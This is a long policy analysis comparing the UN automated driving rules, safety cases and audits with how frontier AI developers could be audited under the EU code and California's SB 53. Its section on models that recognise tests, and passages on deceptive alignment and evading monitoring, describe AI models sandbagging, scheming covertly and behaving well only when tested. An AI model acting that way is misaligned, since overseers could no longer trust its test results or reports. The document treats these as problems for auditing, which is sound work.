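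A careful company may see less need for a common rule than the argument assumes, because an accident can remove a competitor as well as damage an industry. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Cruise's rival Waymo kept operating and later expanded.

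A government can want to avoid an accident and still take large risks. It may believe that its own developers are careful, that the danger comes from the other side, and that falling behind would be worse than a small chance of disaster. It would then support safety rules that required little of its developers and resist any that slowed them down. Compliance would also be harder to check than it was under the naval agreement. A captain could see whether the other ship kept its distance, but neither government can easily see how the other's developers train and test their models.

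The shared interest is therefore most likely to support rules that protect both countries without holding either back. Examples include a duty to warn other governments when a model gets out of its developer's control, and a common duty to test whether models can help people make pathogens, with each country keeping its test questions secret. American and Chinese experts could write such rules much as they wrote GTR No. 26. A limit on how capable a model may be, or a compulsory delay before a developer trains the next one, would require each government to give up an advantage. Governments did not have to do that when they agreed on vehicle rules in the hope of selling more cars.

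## Safety management, safety cases and audits in the automated driving rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 are mostly process-based rules, with few numerical limits for driving systems. Compliance with such rules depends on how a manufacturer establishes that its system is safe, either instead of or in addition to passing a fixed test. The manufacturer has to manage safety systematically, document its argument that the system is safe, support that argument with tests, and keep monitoring the system once customers are using it.

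### Why a fixed test is not enough

A laboratory can test a headlamp thoroughly because the lamp has one function. A technician measures the light at specified points and compares the readings with the limits.

A driving system has to cope with more situations on open roads than a test track can reproduce. If an encounter with a pedestrian depended on only ten factors, such as the car's speed, the light and the pedestrian's height, and each could take five values, there would be 5¹⁰ combinations, or almost ten million. Testing one every minute, day and night, would take more than eighteen years, and real encounters depend on far more than ten factors.

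Counting deaths on public roads before approval would not be a practical way to establish safety either. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. If a driving system were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be about e^(−n/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at 300 million miles. A manufacturer would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its system had a lower death rate. After each major software update, it would also have to justify counting miles driven before the update.

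Engineers can also tune a product to a test they can predict, as Volkswagen's did. In its earlier rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Union concluded that driving systems were too complex to approve on tests alone and that manufacturers' documentation had to supplement the tests. Siddartha Khastgir, whose research group supplied evidence for the UN rules, calls the safety case and continuous learning from deployment "a departure from traditional vehicle regulations" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

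The rules include requirements for how the car drives, but most of these describe a result without giving a measurement. In the January 2026 draft, which Sidley quotes, "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and a system that cannot avoid a collision must aim to make it less severe. A few requirements are easier to check. According to Sandhu and colleagues, it must be possible to shut a system down remotely and keep it off until someone restores authorisation. The framework also assumes that a system will not change its driving behaviour by learning on the road, so the software in the car should be the version the manufacturer assessed.

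### The safety management system

A safety management system is the organisation, procedures and records a company uses to control safety over a product's life. Under the UN rules, it must cover development, production, deployment and the years afterwards, and it must undergo periodic independent audits from inside and outside the company.

An auditor might pick a fault that a test driver reported and check who received the report, whether an engineer assessed the risk, and whether anyone repeated the test after the fix. The auditor might also ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release, because staff may be afraid to use even excellent procedures.

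The manufacturer's organisation matters because an authority cannot redo its whole assessment after every software update, so it has to rely on the manufacturer to notice when an update creates a new risk. A weak organisation also undermines the other evidence. TRL, a British transport research company, points out in its work on monitoring automated vehicles that a manufacturer's safety management system determines how well the manufacturer can write its safety case and monitor its vehicles.

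These duties extend to suppliers too, which raises the question of whom to audit when a carmaker buys its driving system from another company. In October 2026 the United Kingdom and its approval authority suggested that authorities might approve a driving system separately from the vehicle, so that the supplier would not have to repeat the same assessment for every model that used it. But according to their paper on GlobalAutoRegs, the companies might withhold information from each other, and it could be unclear which was legally responsible. As a compromise, they suggested sharing the safety management requirements between the companies and still validating the system in actual vehicles.

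### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some frontier AI developers now write them too. Under the automated driving rules, the manufacturer must first define the use, including the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system will drive. It then makes claims about the system's safety and supports them with arguments and evidence. The approval authority, or an assessor in countries that use the GTR, then reviews the case (Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, 2026).

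The following example, with invented figures, shows how one claim can pass from hazard to audit finding. The hazard is that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, which hides them until the car is too close to stop. The engineers estimate that the pedestrian will become visible 12 metres ahead of the car. They claim that the system will stop in time in all the conditions for which they designed it, including rain.

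They argue that the system recognises that a parked vehicle could hide someone and slows to 30 km/h. It then detects the pedestrian and starts braking within half a second, and the brakes reduce the car's speed by 7 metres per second every second. The car needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the rate at which the brakes slow it. The table applies this formula, assuming that a slippery wet road reduces a from 7 to 4.

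| Speed and road surface | Distance needed to stop | Result if the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 20.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h |
| 30 km/h, dry | 9.1 m | Stops 2.9 m short |
| 30 km/h, wet | 12.8 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h |
| 25 km/h, wet | 9.5 m | Stops 2.5 m short |

The manufacturer submits simulations of streets with parked vehicles, track runs with a dummy pedestrian, and brake measurements as evidence. All the track runs were on a dry surface. An auditor who notices this would find that the evidence does not support the claim, because the claim includes rain. The manufacturer could make the system slow to 25 km/h in the wet and test it again, or prevent it from operating in rain.

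The auditor should also ask why the company's own reviewers missed the gap, since they may have missed others. So a finding about one claim can lead to a finding about the safety management system.

### Simulation, track tests and road tests

The manufacturer has to combine three kinds of testing because each makes up for a weakness in the others. A computer can simulate the van encounter a million times, with pedestrians of different heights and walking speeds, but it may get the physics or the sensors wrong. A test track has real brakes and real cameras but allows far fewer runs. Driving on public roads reveals situations that nobody thought to simulate, but the dangerous ones are rare and testers cannot safely stage them there.

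The rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. In the van example, engineers could run the same forty encounters on the track and in the simulator, then compare when the system first detects the pedestrian and where the car stops. If the results matched on a dry day but the simulated camera never had water on its lens, the simulations would be good evidence for dry weather but poor evidence for rain, however many the manufacturer ran. Sidley notes that authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and may demand demonstrations or more tests.

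Governments are still working out how much to trust simulation. The United Kingdom and the European Commission have proposed using the approach in Regulation No. 185 to let manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones under other vehicle rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, participants at a workshop on the idea had not yet settled how credible a simulation must be, what safety margin to add for its errors, or what qualifications the authorities need.

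Even a perfect simulator would not help if the manufacturer never simulated the van. Regulators are therefore supposed to check that the manufacturer's chosen scenarios cover what it could reasonably foresee. This may be the hardest part of the audit, since the auditor has to think of what is missing from a file that could run to thousands of pages. The EU's own rules require a vehicle to anticipate danger, as the car does when it slows beside the van, but ETSC criticised them for not adequately providing for assessing whether it does.

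### Monitoring and reporting after sale

Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, send a follow-up report within 30 days where the rules require one, and submit safety data every year. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications and driving outside the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for.

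Suppose the reports show that cars repeatedly brake late when children step out from behind vans. The engineers had tested with an adult-sized dummy, but a child may stay hidden for longer. The manufacturer would have to investigate, revise its estimate of 12 metres, and correct the safety case and, if necessary, the software.

One proposal for the official guidance, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, would list "systematic or repeated" departures from the driving requirements among the failures that manufacturers must report. Without this wording, a manufacturer could treat each late stop as an isolated event. Under the proposal, if a failure also reveals an unreasonable risk, a single report mentioning that risk would be enough.

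### What counts as a competent and careful driver

The standard requires freedom from unreasonable risk and safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but it sets no numerical threshold for either.

"Unreasonable" implies that some risk will remain and that someone must decide whether it is acceptable. The robotaxi company Waymo makes that decision before each new deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper by Waymo staff (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), describes the decision as a risk assessment and proposes criteria for the review. A company's criteria can make its decisions more consistent, but a government cannot use them to determine how much risk the public should accept.

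The comparison with a human driver is more concrete, and it deliberately uses a careful driver rather than the average one. The British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) explains that average drivers include people who are distracted, drunk or careless. A system could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. The department cites Waymo's finding that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. This suggests that the cars drive more safely than the average person, but it doesn't show how they compare with a careful one.

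People also disagree about whether the standard is high enough. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. Some thought all three standards were too low, according to the Scottish Law Commission. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

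The parked van example shows that how safe a system looks depends heavily on which human driver it is compared with. Suppose another manufacturer's system stays at 50 km/h beside the van and hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. A human driver who also stayed at 50 and took a full second to react would hit the pedestrian at 50, before starting to brake. The system looks good compared with that driver, but dangerous compared with one who had slowed to 30 because of the van and who, with the same reaction time, would hit the pedestrian at about 15. Most people would call the second driver the careful one, but they might not agree that a careful driver slows to exactly 30.

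Regulators have begun to decide for themselves what the phrase means. For a simpler kind of system that keeps a car in its lane, the Dutch approval authority is considering the standard of a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. British officials have adapted the framework examiners use in driving tests to judge a vehicle's behaviour, such as how well it anticipates hazards. Both approaches start from the driving test, but the Dutch standard is presumably higher, since it describes a driver who qualifies to train as an examiner rather than one who has just passed.

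A numerical target would be clearer, and some people who responded to the British government asked for one. The ministry rejected the idea because early trials are too small to give statistically significant results and crash figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. Both reasons are sound before approval but weaken as fleets grow, so governments could add numerical targets later.

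A good crash rate could also conceal serious problems. For example, a system might prevent many collisions between cars but hit more pedestrians. RoSPA, a British accident prevention charity, warns that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. The safety engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen propose six criteria, including that a system should reduce overall risk, not shift risk onto vulnerable people and not drive negligently. The UN standard does not settle how to weigh fewer deaths among passengers against more among pedestrians. Britain's draft principles address part of this by requiring vehicles to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

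### Would two countries reach the same verdict?

Two authorities would probably reject a safety case that ignored rain. But they could easily disagree about a careful one that compared the system with a driver who slows to 40 km/h in rain, and neither would clearly be misreading the rules.

Some of the difficulty comes from the text of Regulation No. 185. In September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out that some of its requirements have no matching assessment provision, and some of its assessment provisions have no matching requirement. When a requirement has no assessment provision, an authority has to decide for itself how to check it. The informal group on automated driving is due to discuss the mismatch in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

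Traffic rules differ between countries, so an authority may have to judge whether a car will obey another country's traffic laws. ETSC argued that auditors could not establish this from documents alone, and that someone should test the car on the other country's roads and check that it recognises the border. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require an authority granting an approval that covers other territories to notify the authorities in those territories at least 30 days beforehand, with time for review and a way to settle disputes. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations opposed compulsory notice but were willing to share safety documents and lists of the territories where a system complied.

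WP.29's main answer is the Guidance and Interpretation Document, which sets passages of the regulation beside explanations and examples. It covers everything from the safety management system to reporting after sale, and adds no new obligations. Under a proposed passage, manufacturers could choose how to apply the competent-driver standard, and no single approach would be presumed better than another (GlobalAutoRegs). That is fair to manufacturers with different designs, but two of them could submit files that are hard to compare, and an authority could not reject a file simply because it preferred another method.

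The guidance is still a draft. GRVA reviewed it in September 2026 and sent a revised version to WP.29 for consideration in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Some governments had wanted to finish it sooner, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. Regulation No. 185 could enter into force at the end of January, so the first authorities to apply it may have to work from a draft.

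The United States is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. It will take public comments until at least July 2027. American and European assessors could therefore end up with different explanations of similar ideas.

GRVA has also set up workshops where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. Canada, France and Japan chair them, and the secretaries come from OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies. The first workshop took place on 15 October 2026. Participants could find out how far authorities differ by giving several of them the same anonymised safety case and comparing the verdicts. It would be better to do this before a country has to accept another's approval of a system it would have refused.

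### What the cybersecurity and software rules showed

WP.29 had already tried this method on a smaller scale. In June 2020 it adopted UN Regulation No. 155 (R155) on cybersecurity and No. 156 (R156) on software updates, and both entered into force in January 2021. Under R155 a manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it has a sound system for managing cybersecurity. It must then show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each type of vehicle. R156 takes a similar approach to how manufacturers prepare, record and deliver updates.

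The EU applied R155 to new types of vehicle from July 2022 and to all new vehicles from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of its 718 sports cars in the EU that year because adapting their older electronics would have cost too much. Volkswagen dropped its small Up partly for the same reason. Porsche kept selling the petrol Macan in the United States, where R155 does not apply. A process-based rule can therefore keep a product off the market, though these companies chose to withdraw old designs rather than failing an audit of new ones.

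Governments expected auditors to differ and created a procedure to deal with it. At least 14 days before an authority grants its first approval under R155, it must upload information about its assessment to the secure UN database, and it must do so again whenever it changes its methods or criteria. Other authorities then have 14 days to comment. This should expose an unusually lenient method if someone reads the documents, but it is less useful for finding an auditor who applies a good method carelessly.

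The rules also needed further explanation. R156 has its own interpretation document, which a recent proposal would update to match amendments to the regulation (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026)). In September 2026, GRVA approved a supplement to clarify the scope of R155, more than five years after that regulation entered into force. Guidance on the automated driving rules will therefore probably still be needed after March 2027.

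There is much less evidence that cars have become harder to attack. In July 2025 the security company PCA Cyber Security disclosed flaws in Bluetooth software used by Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Škoda. The supplier had issued fixes ten months earlier, but some had still not reached cars. This one case doesn't show that R155 failed, since there might have been more such flaws without it. To measure the regulation's effect properly, security researchers could spend equal effort attacking approved models and older ones from the same manufacturers, then compare the flaws they found. Governments could have planned such a study before R155 took effect, and they could still plan one for the automated driving rules.

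### Do audits reward paperwork?

Critics of process-based rules argue that a company can learn to produce good documents without making a good product. Auditors see the product mostly through the company's own records, and polished records can hide weaknesses that a crash test could reveal.

Japan's approval system included an audit of each manufacturer's quality control as well as a review of documents and sample vehicles. In June 2024 the government announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had broken the rules in certification tests, in some cases by submitting false data. Japan responded by adding checks on the product itself. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) reports that since April 2026 the authorities have also tested samples of production vehicles after approving a type.

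Even so, the process-based approach may spread further. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" to WP.29's group on AI, which would regulate AI in vehicles through organisational processes instead of technical requirements. One advertised benefit is that authorities would not have to approve a vehicle again after each update to its AI model. That would save a lot of work, but it would also remove an opportunity for someone outside the company to test the updated vehicle.

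Defenders of the UN rules reply that reports from cars on the road will correct for what the audit misses. A manufacturer can write a persuasive argument about parked vans, but if its cars keep hitting pedestrians, the reports will show that the argument was wrong. FIA, the international motoring federation, takes a similar view in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), saying that the "true test" of these systems will come from operational experience.

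Authorities may be able to detect danger before many crashes happen. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on early warning signs, based on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, which used the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But the records came from human drivers, and automated vehicles may crash in other ways. A measure of following distance would also be little help in detecting the risk to a pedestrian behind a van.

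Authorities have yet to build the system that the reply describes. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) said that safety assessment of automated vehicles in use "remains conceptual, not yet operational". A list on GlobalAutoRegs of work for after the June vote still included the practical side of monitoring.

Reporting also depends on the honesty of the company that files the report. After the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The data recorder that the UN rules require should make such omissions easier to catch, because investigators can compare the company's account with the recording. But investigators have to learn of an incident before they can ask for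 the data, and they will still need the manufacturer's help to interpret it.

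## Auditing frontier AI developers under a shared international rule

Frontier AI developers already have to produce many of the documents that an auditor would request from a carmaker. The European Union and California both require them to manage severe risks systematically and to report serious incidents. It is less clear what an auditor could conclude from them, because a developer cannot define the use of a general-purpose model as narrowly as a carmaker defines where its automated driving system may operate, and governments have not agreed how safe such a model has to be.

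### What developers must already document

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks (those that could harm society on a large scale), report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties.

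The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer writes a framework for managing these risks, assesses each model before release, and then sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report must include the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each evaluation, and the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

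The AI Office does not have to approve the model. It receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version first. In this respect Europe's approach to AI resembles American self-certification of cars more than European type approval.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. They must also send the state confidential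 summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Several developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required one. An example on the website of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has chapters on testing teams, monitoring after release, incident response and record keeping, most of which an auditor of carmakers would recognise (METR (2025)). But the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares eight developers, found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, the three Chinese companies among them. Some developers measure risk partly against what competitors have released, so standards could fall across the industry without any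 company departing from its own framework.

### Vehicle and AI duties compared

The table sets these duties beside those in the automated driving rules and marks the main gaps.

| Duty | UN automated driving rules | EU code | California's SB 53 | Developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management system | Required for the product's whole life | Required, with a review at least once a year | Developer must publish a framework and follow it | Common among US developers. Missing: several Chinese ones |
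| Safety case | Required. Missing: a numerical limit on risk | Developer must justify the remaining risk. Missing: a set structure for the argument | Summaries of risk assessments. Missing: a full safety case | Some promise one |
| Test credibility | Developer must show that simulations match reality | Tests must be reproducible and reflect real use | Developer describes its methods. Missing: a common standard | Missing: a common standard |
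| Incident reporting | Prompt reports, follow-ups and yearly data | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if harm is imminent | Missing: a common duty |
| Outside audit | Required periodically | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions. Missing: a compulsory audit of the company | Missing | Voluntary and uneven |

The biggest gap is the lack of a required outside audit of how the developer responds to test results. The code requires independent experts to test a model, but it leaves this audit mainly to the developer's internal auditors, with outside ones joining "as appropriate".

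A developer may skip even the outside tests if it searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds none. That could happen often. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that those few design their studies differently from one another because they have no technical standards. The Forum is the developers' association, so it might have an interest in playing down what outsiders can do, but its members also have to find and hire these evaluators.

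### A model has no stated operating conditions

A carmaker that cannot show its driving system is safe in rain can stop it from driving in rain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), points out that a safety case traditionally concerns "a given application in a given operating environment". A general-purpose model has no single application. Its behaviour also varies with the wording of a request, and its risks can change when someone trains it further or connects it to other software, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes.

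In a hypothetical audit, a developer claims that its model cannot give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. It argues that the model refuses such requests and that a filter blocks any harmful answer that gets through. As evidence, it submits a month of tests in which biologists tried to get help from the chat version and failed. The auditor then discovers that business customers can train the model further on their own data, which may weaken its refusals, and that nobody has tested a retrained version.

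This is the same kind of gap as the missing wet-road tests in the example of the pedestrian behind a van, and the remedies are similar. The developer can either withdraw the retraining service, or test retrained versions and revise the case.

Developers can therefore set something like operating conditions for a model that runs on their own computers by limiting it to vetted customers, restricting the tools it uses, or filtering out certain subjects. Each resulting safety claim covers one kind of harm by one route, which is much narrower than a claim that the model is safe. An auditor would need many such claims and could not be sure that the list was complete. If the developer publishes the weights, it can no longer enforce these conditions, because any user can remove the filters and retrain the model. The safety case would then have to show that the risk was acceptable without those safeguards.

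The EU code deals with part of the problem. A developer must test its model with the kinds of software and tools it expects customers to use, and must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker to extract dangerous help. It must also explain its assumptions about use, and update the Model Report if a change in use seriously undermines the report's conclusions. The update requirement is sensible, but it depends on the developer noticing what its customers have built.

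### No careful driver to compare with

An assessor of a driving system can at least compare what it did beside a parked van with what a careful driver would have done. The International Transport Forum's intergovernmental report *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) acknowledges that this comparison is imperfect even for cars.

Comparing a model with a careful human would be of little use for catastrophic misuse. A careful biologist would never knowingly help a terrorist, so a model held to that standard would be allowed no failures, and no developer could show that its model met it. Loss of control has no human equivalent to compare with.

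Under the code, each developer defines the risk it will accept. The developer divides a risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It also adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests and for people bypassing its safeguards. Two developers could follow these steps, measure the same ability in their models, and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them.

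Under the code, a developer may skip some duties if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on tests of relevant abilities. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can be the reference even if it never went through the code's full assessment. The developer must know enough about the older model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves work on minor models, but it comes close to treating the absence of a known problem as evidence of safety. It also does not help with the most important case, a new model that is more capable than its predecessors.

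British safety law takes another approach. It requires companies to reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", the point at which the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues suggest this principle for frontier AI but recognise that it is difficult to apply to human extinction. Engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity, so even a tiny probability of extinction seems intolerable. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance amounts to eight million. No existing test can show which of these figures is closer to the truth.

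Experts in China and the West seem to agree that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks from frontier AI are still poorly understood. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, reaches this conclusion. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds before release, but agreeing on what those thresholds should be is much harder than agreeing to set them.

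### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it. The model could then behave well only during tests, or conceal an ability by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models could already tell tests from real use fairly well in 2025. Needham and colleagues gave several models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, a review by more than a hundred experts, warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before.

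This ability makes good test results harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to reason about explicit rules against covert behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite the work as an example of reducing risk, because scheming fell from over 10% to under 1%. But the researchers could not rule out that part of the fall came from models realising they were being tested. Even a rate of 0.5% would produce 5,000 covert actions across a million similar tasks, although most real tasks give models less reason to act covertly than the tests did.

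The EU code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The code requires developers to use the best available methods to reduce this risk and to give evaluators suitable access, which can include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. These measures help, but a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted.

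For cars, the International Transport Forum recommends updating and randomising test scenarios so that manufacturers cannot tune a vehicle to them. Randomised questions would also stop a developer from training a model on the answers, but they would not help if every question still looked like part of a test.

A better check would work like the road measurements that exposed the diesel cars. An auditor could take anonymised records of real use and compare the model's behaviour in them with its behaviour in similar tests. A large difference would cast doubt on all the test results. However, this check is possible only once people are using the model, and ordinary records will contain few serious attempts to build a weapon.

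### The state of research on safety cases for AI

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, but researchers have worked seriously on them for frontier AI only since about 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority, and its staff have since drafted outlines for particular claims, including that a model lacks the ability to carry out certain cyberattacks and that outside controls would contain a model even if it tried to misbehave. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their frameworks.

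Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this research uses the method's name without enough of its substance. Most of the proposed safety cases focus on whether a finished model shows dangerous behaviour. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and that firing a bird into it is only one of the later checks. They want a safety case for an AI model to begin with choices about training data and continue until the developer withdraws the model. Their own example covers both a model helping with weapons and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

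A safety case written just before a model's release comes too late to influence most of the decisions that matter. A record of the whole development process would make the case better, but not as reliable as one for an engine. An engine maker can calculate the stress that a blade will bear, but an AI developer cannot calculate what a model will do from a list of the data it removed from training.

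Some of the other problems they raise would be easier to fix. One published outline goes straight from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. An auditor needs that explanation, since a model might fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools. Researchers also have no agreed list of hazards. They have not settled whether a model's occasional pursuit of the wrong goal is a hazard in itself or only when it could kill thousands of people.

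Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that developers should write safety cases. He argues that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides could be satisfied if developers had to include the strongest evidence against their own claims and auditors checked that they had not left any out.

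*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers reusable templates, including ones for models that change after release and for evaluations where nobody knows the right answer. Templates make safety cases easier to compare, but they cannot set the missing standard for how much risk is acceptable.

### WP.29's own attempt to deal with AI

WP.29 has faced a smaller version of the same problem. According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in November 2024 that at least six UN Regulations, including ones on brakes, steering and driver assistance, require a safety assessment, but that the forum had no framework for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. WP.29 had adopted some guidance that June. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) defines terms and recommends that AI-related software updates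 not significantly change a certified function without further certification. It gives auditors no method for judging how a company developed its AI.

In March 2025 the United Kingdom, also speaking for Germany, proposed a group to fill this gap. Under UNECE's *Proposal to establish an informal working group* (2025), the group would review existing standards and research, write guidance on best practice, report back, and consider whether more work was needed. The United States, which had resisted the idea four months earlier, supported these tasks.

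The group's main task later became more modest. UNECE's *Proposal for revised terms of reference*, which WP.29 adopted in March 2026, calls for a reference document with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission's representative asked whether this would still meet some governments' needs. Sweden's representative supported the change but said authorities would eventually need to know how to assess the use of AI, the problem that had prompted the proposal.

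UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the group sent to WP.29 in June 2026, describes how vehicles use AI, what could go wrong at each stage of development and use, and how companies might manage those risks. Seven of the risks, including poor documentation, weak governance and safety processes that drift over time, apply throughout the system's life. Others arise at particular stages. For example, someone might tamper with the training data, or road conditions might change so much that what the system learned no longer applies. The suggested practices come from existing standards and from the UN rules on cybersecurity and software updates.

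An approval authority could turn this draft into a useful list of questions for a manufacturer but would not learn from it which answers to accept. Germany and Japan proposed adding "recommended requirements" on matters such as datasets, test criteria and thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. AAPC, the American carmakers' association, wanted neutral statements of fact that would not pre-empt regulation. The American expert marked passages that fell outside the group's remit and bracketed others until officials in Washington had discussed them. The document remained reference material without requirements, and the experts were later instructed to avoid "prescriptive guidance" in their drafting.

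The June draft was also unfinished, so WP.29 gave the group another year. In July the chairs backed a plan to correct what UNECE's *Report of the 10th (July 2026) session* (2026) calls "structural shortcomings" and to separate core concepts from ways of applying them. The plan moved a long table matching each risk with suitable practices from the main text to an annex, and put a discussion of ideas that recur across the standards in its place (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). The experts had a reorganised version by September. The new structure should suit WP.29, whose two treaties serve different systems of control.

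The group had advantages that a frontier AI group would lack, including a defined product and authorities with long experience of auditing the companies that make it. Its members still found it much easier to list risks than to agree on what a company should have to do about them.

### What governments could harmonise first

Governments could start by agreeing on definitions. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while the threshold in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is ten times higher. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The EU code gives no such figures. Governments could keep different thresholds and still agree on how to count calculations, what "loss of control" means,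 and when two versions of a model count as the same model.

A common incident report would do more good. Whether a developer must report an incident can currently depend on where it does business. If thieves copy a model's weights but nobody is hurt, the EU code gives the developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside any test and without doing damage, California requires a report if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code's deadlines depend mostly on harm or a security breach, so the developer might only have to consider updating its Model Report.

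A shared form could cover both events and use the EU code's existing headings, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the root cause. The International Transport Forum recommends that reports on automated vehicles include the distance driven, because ten crashes in a thousand miles is a much higher rate than ten in a billion. AI developers could likewise state how many similar tasks the model had performed. Governments would also have to set up offices to receive the reports. The World Internet Conference's report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

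Safety cases could have the same main headings everywhere: the harm in question, the claim, the argument, the evidence for and against it, and the person who accepted the remaining risk. They should also state when the justification would stop holding, as the EU code requires, so that auditors know what to watch for after release. Feakins and colleagues warn against turning safety cases into rigid standards, so governments should leave developers free to choose their arguments.

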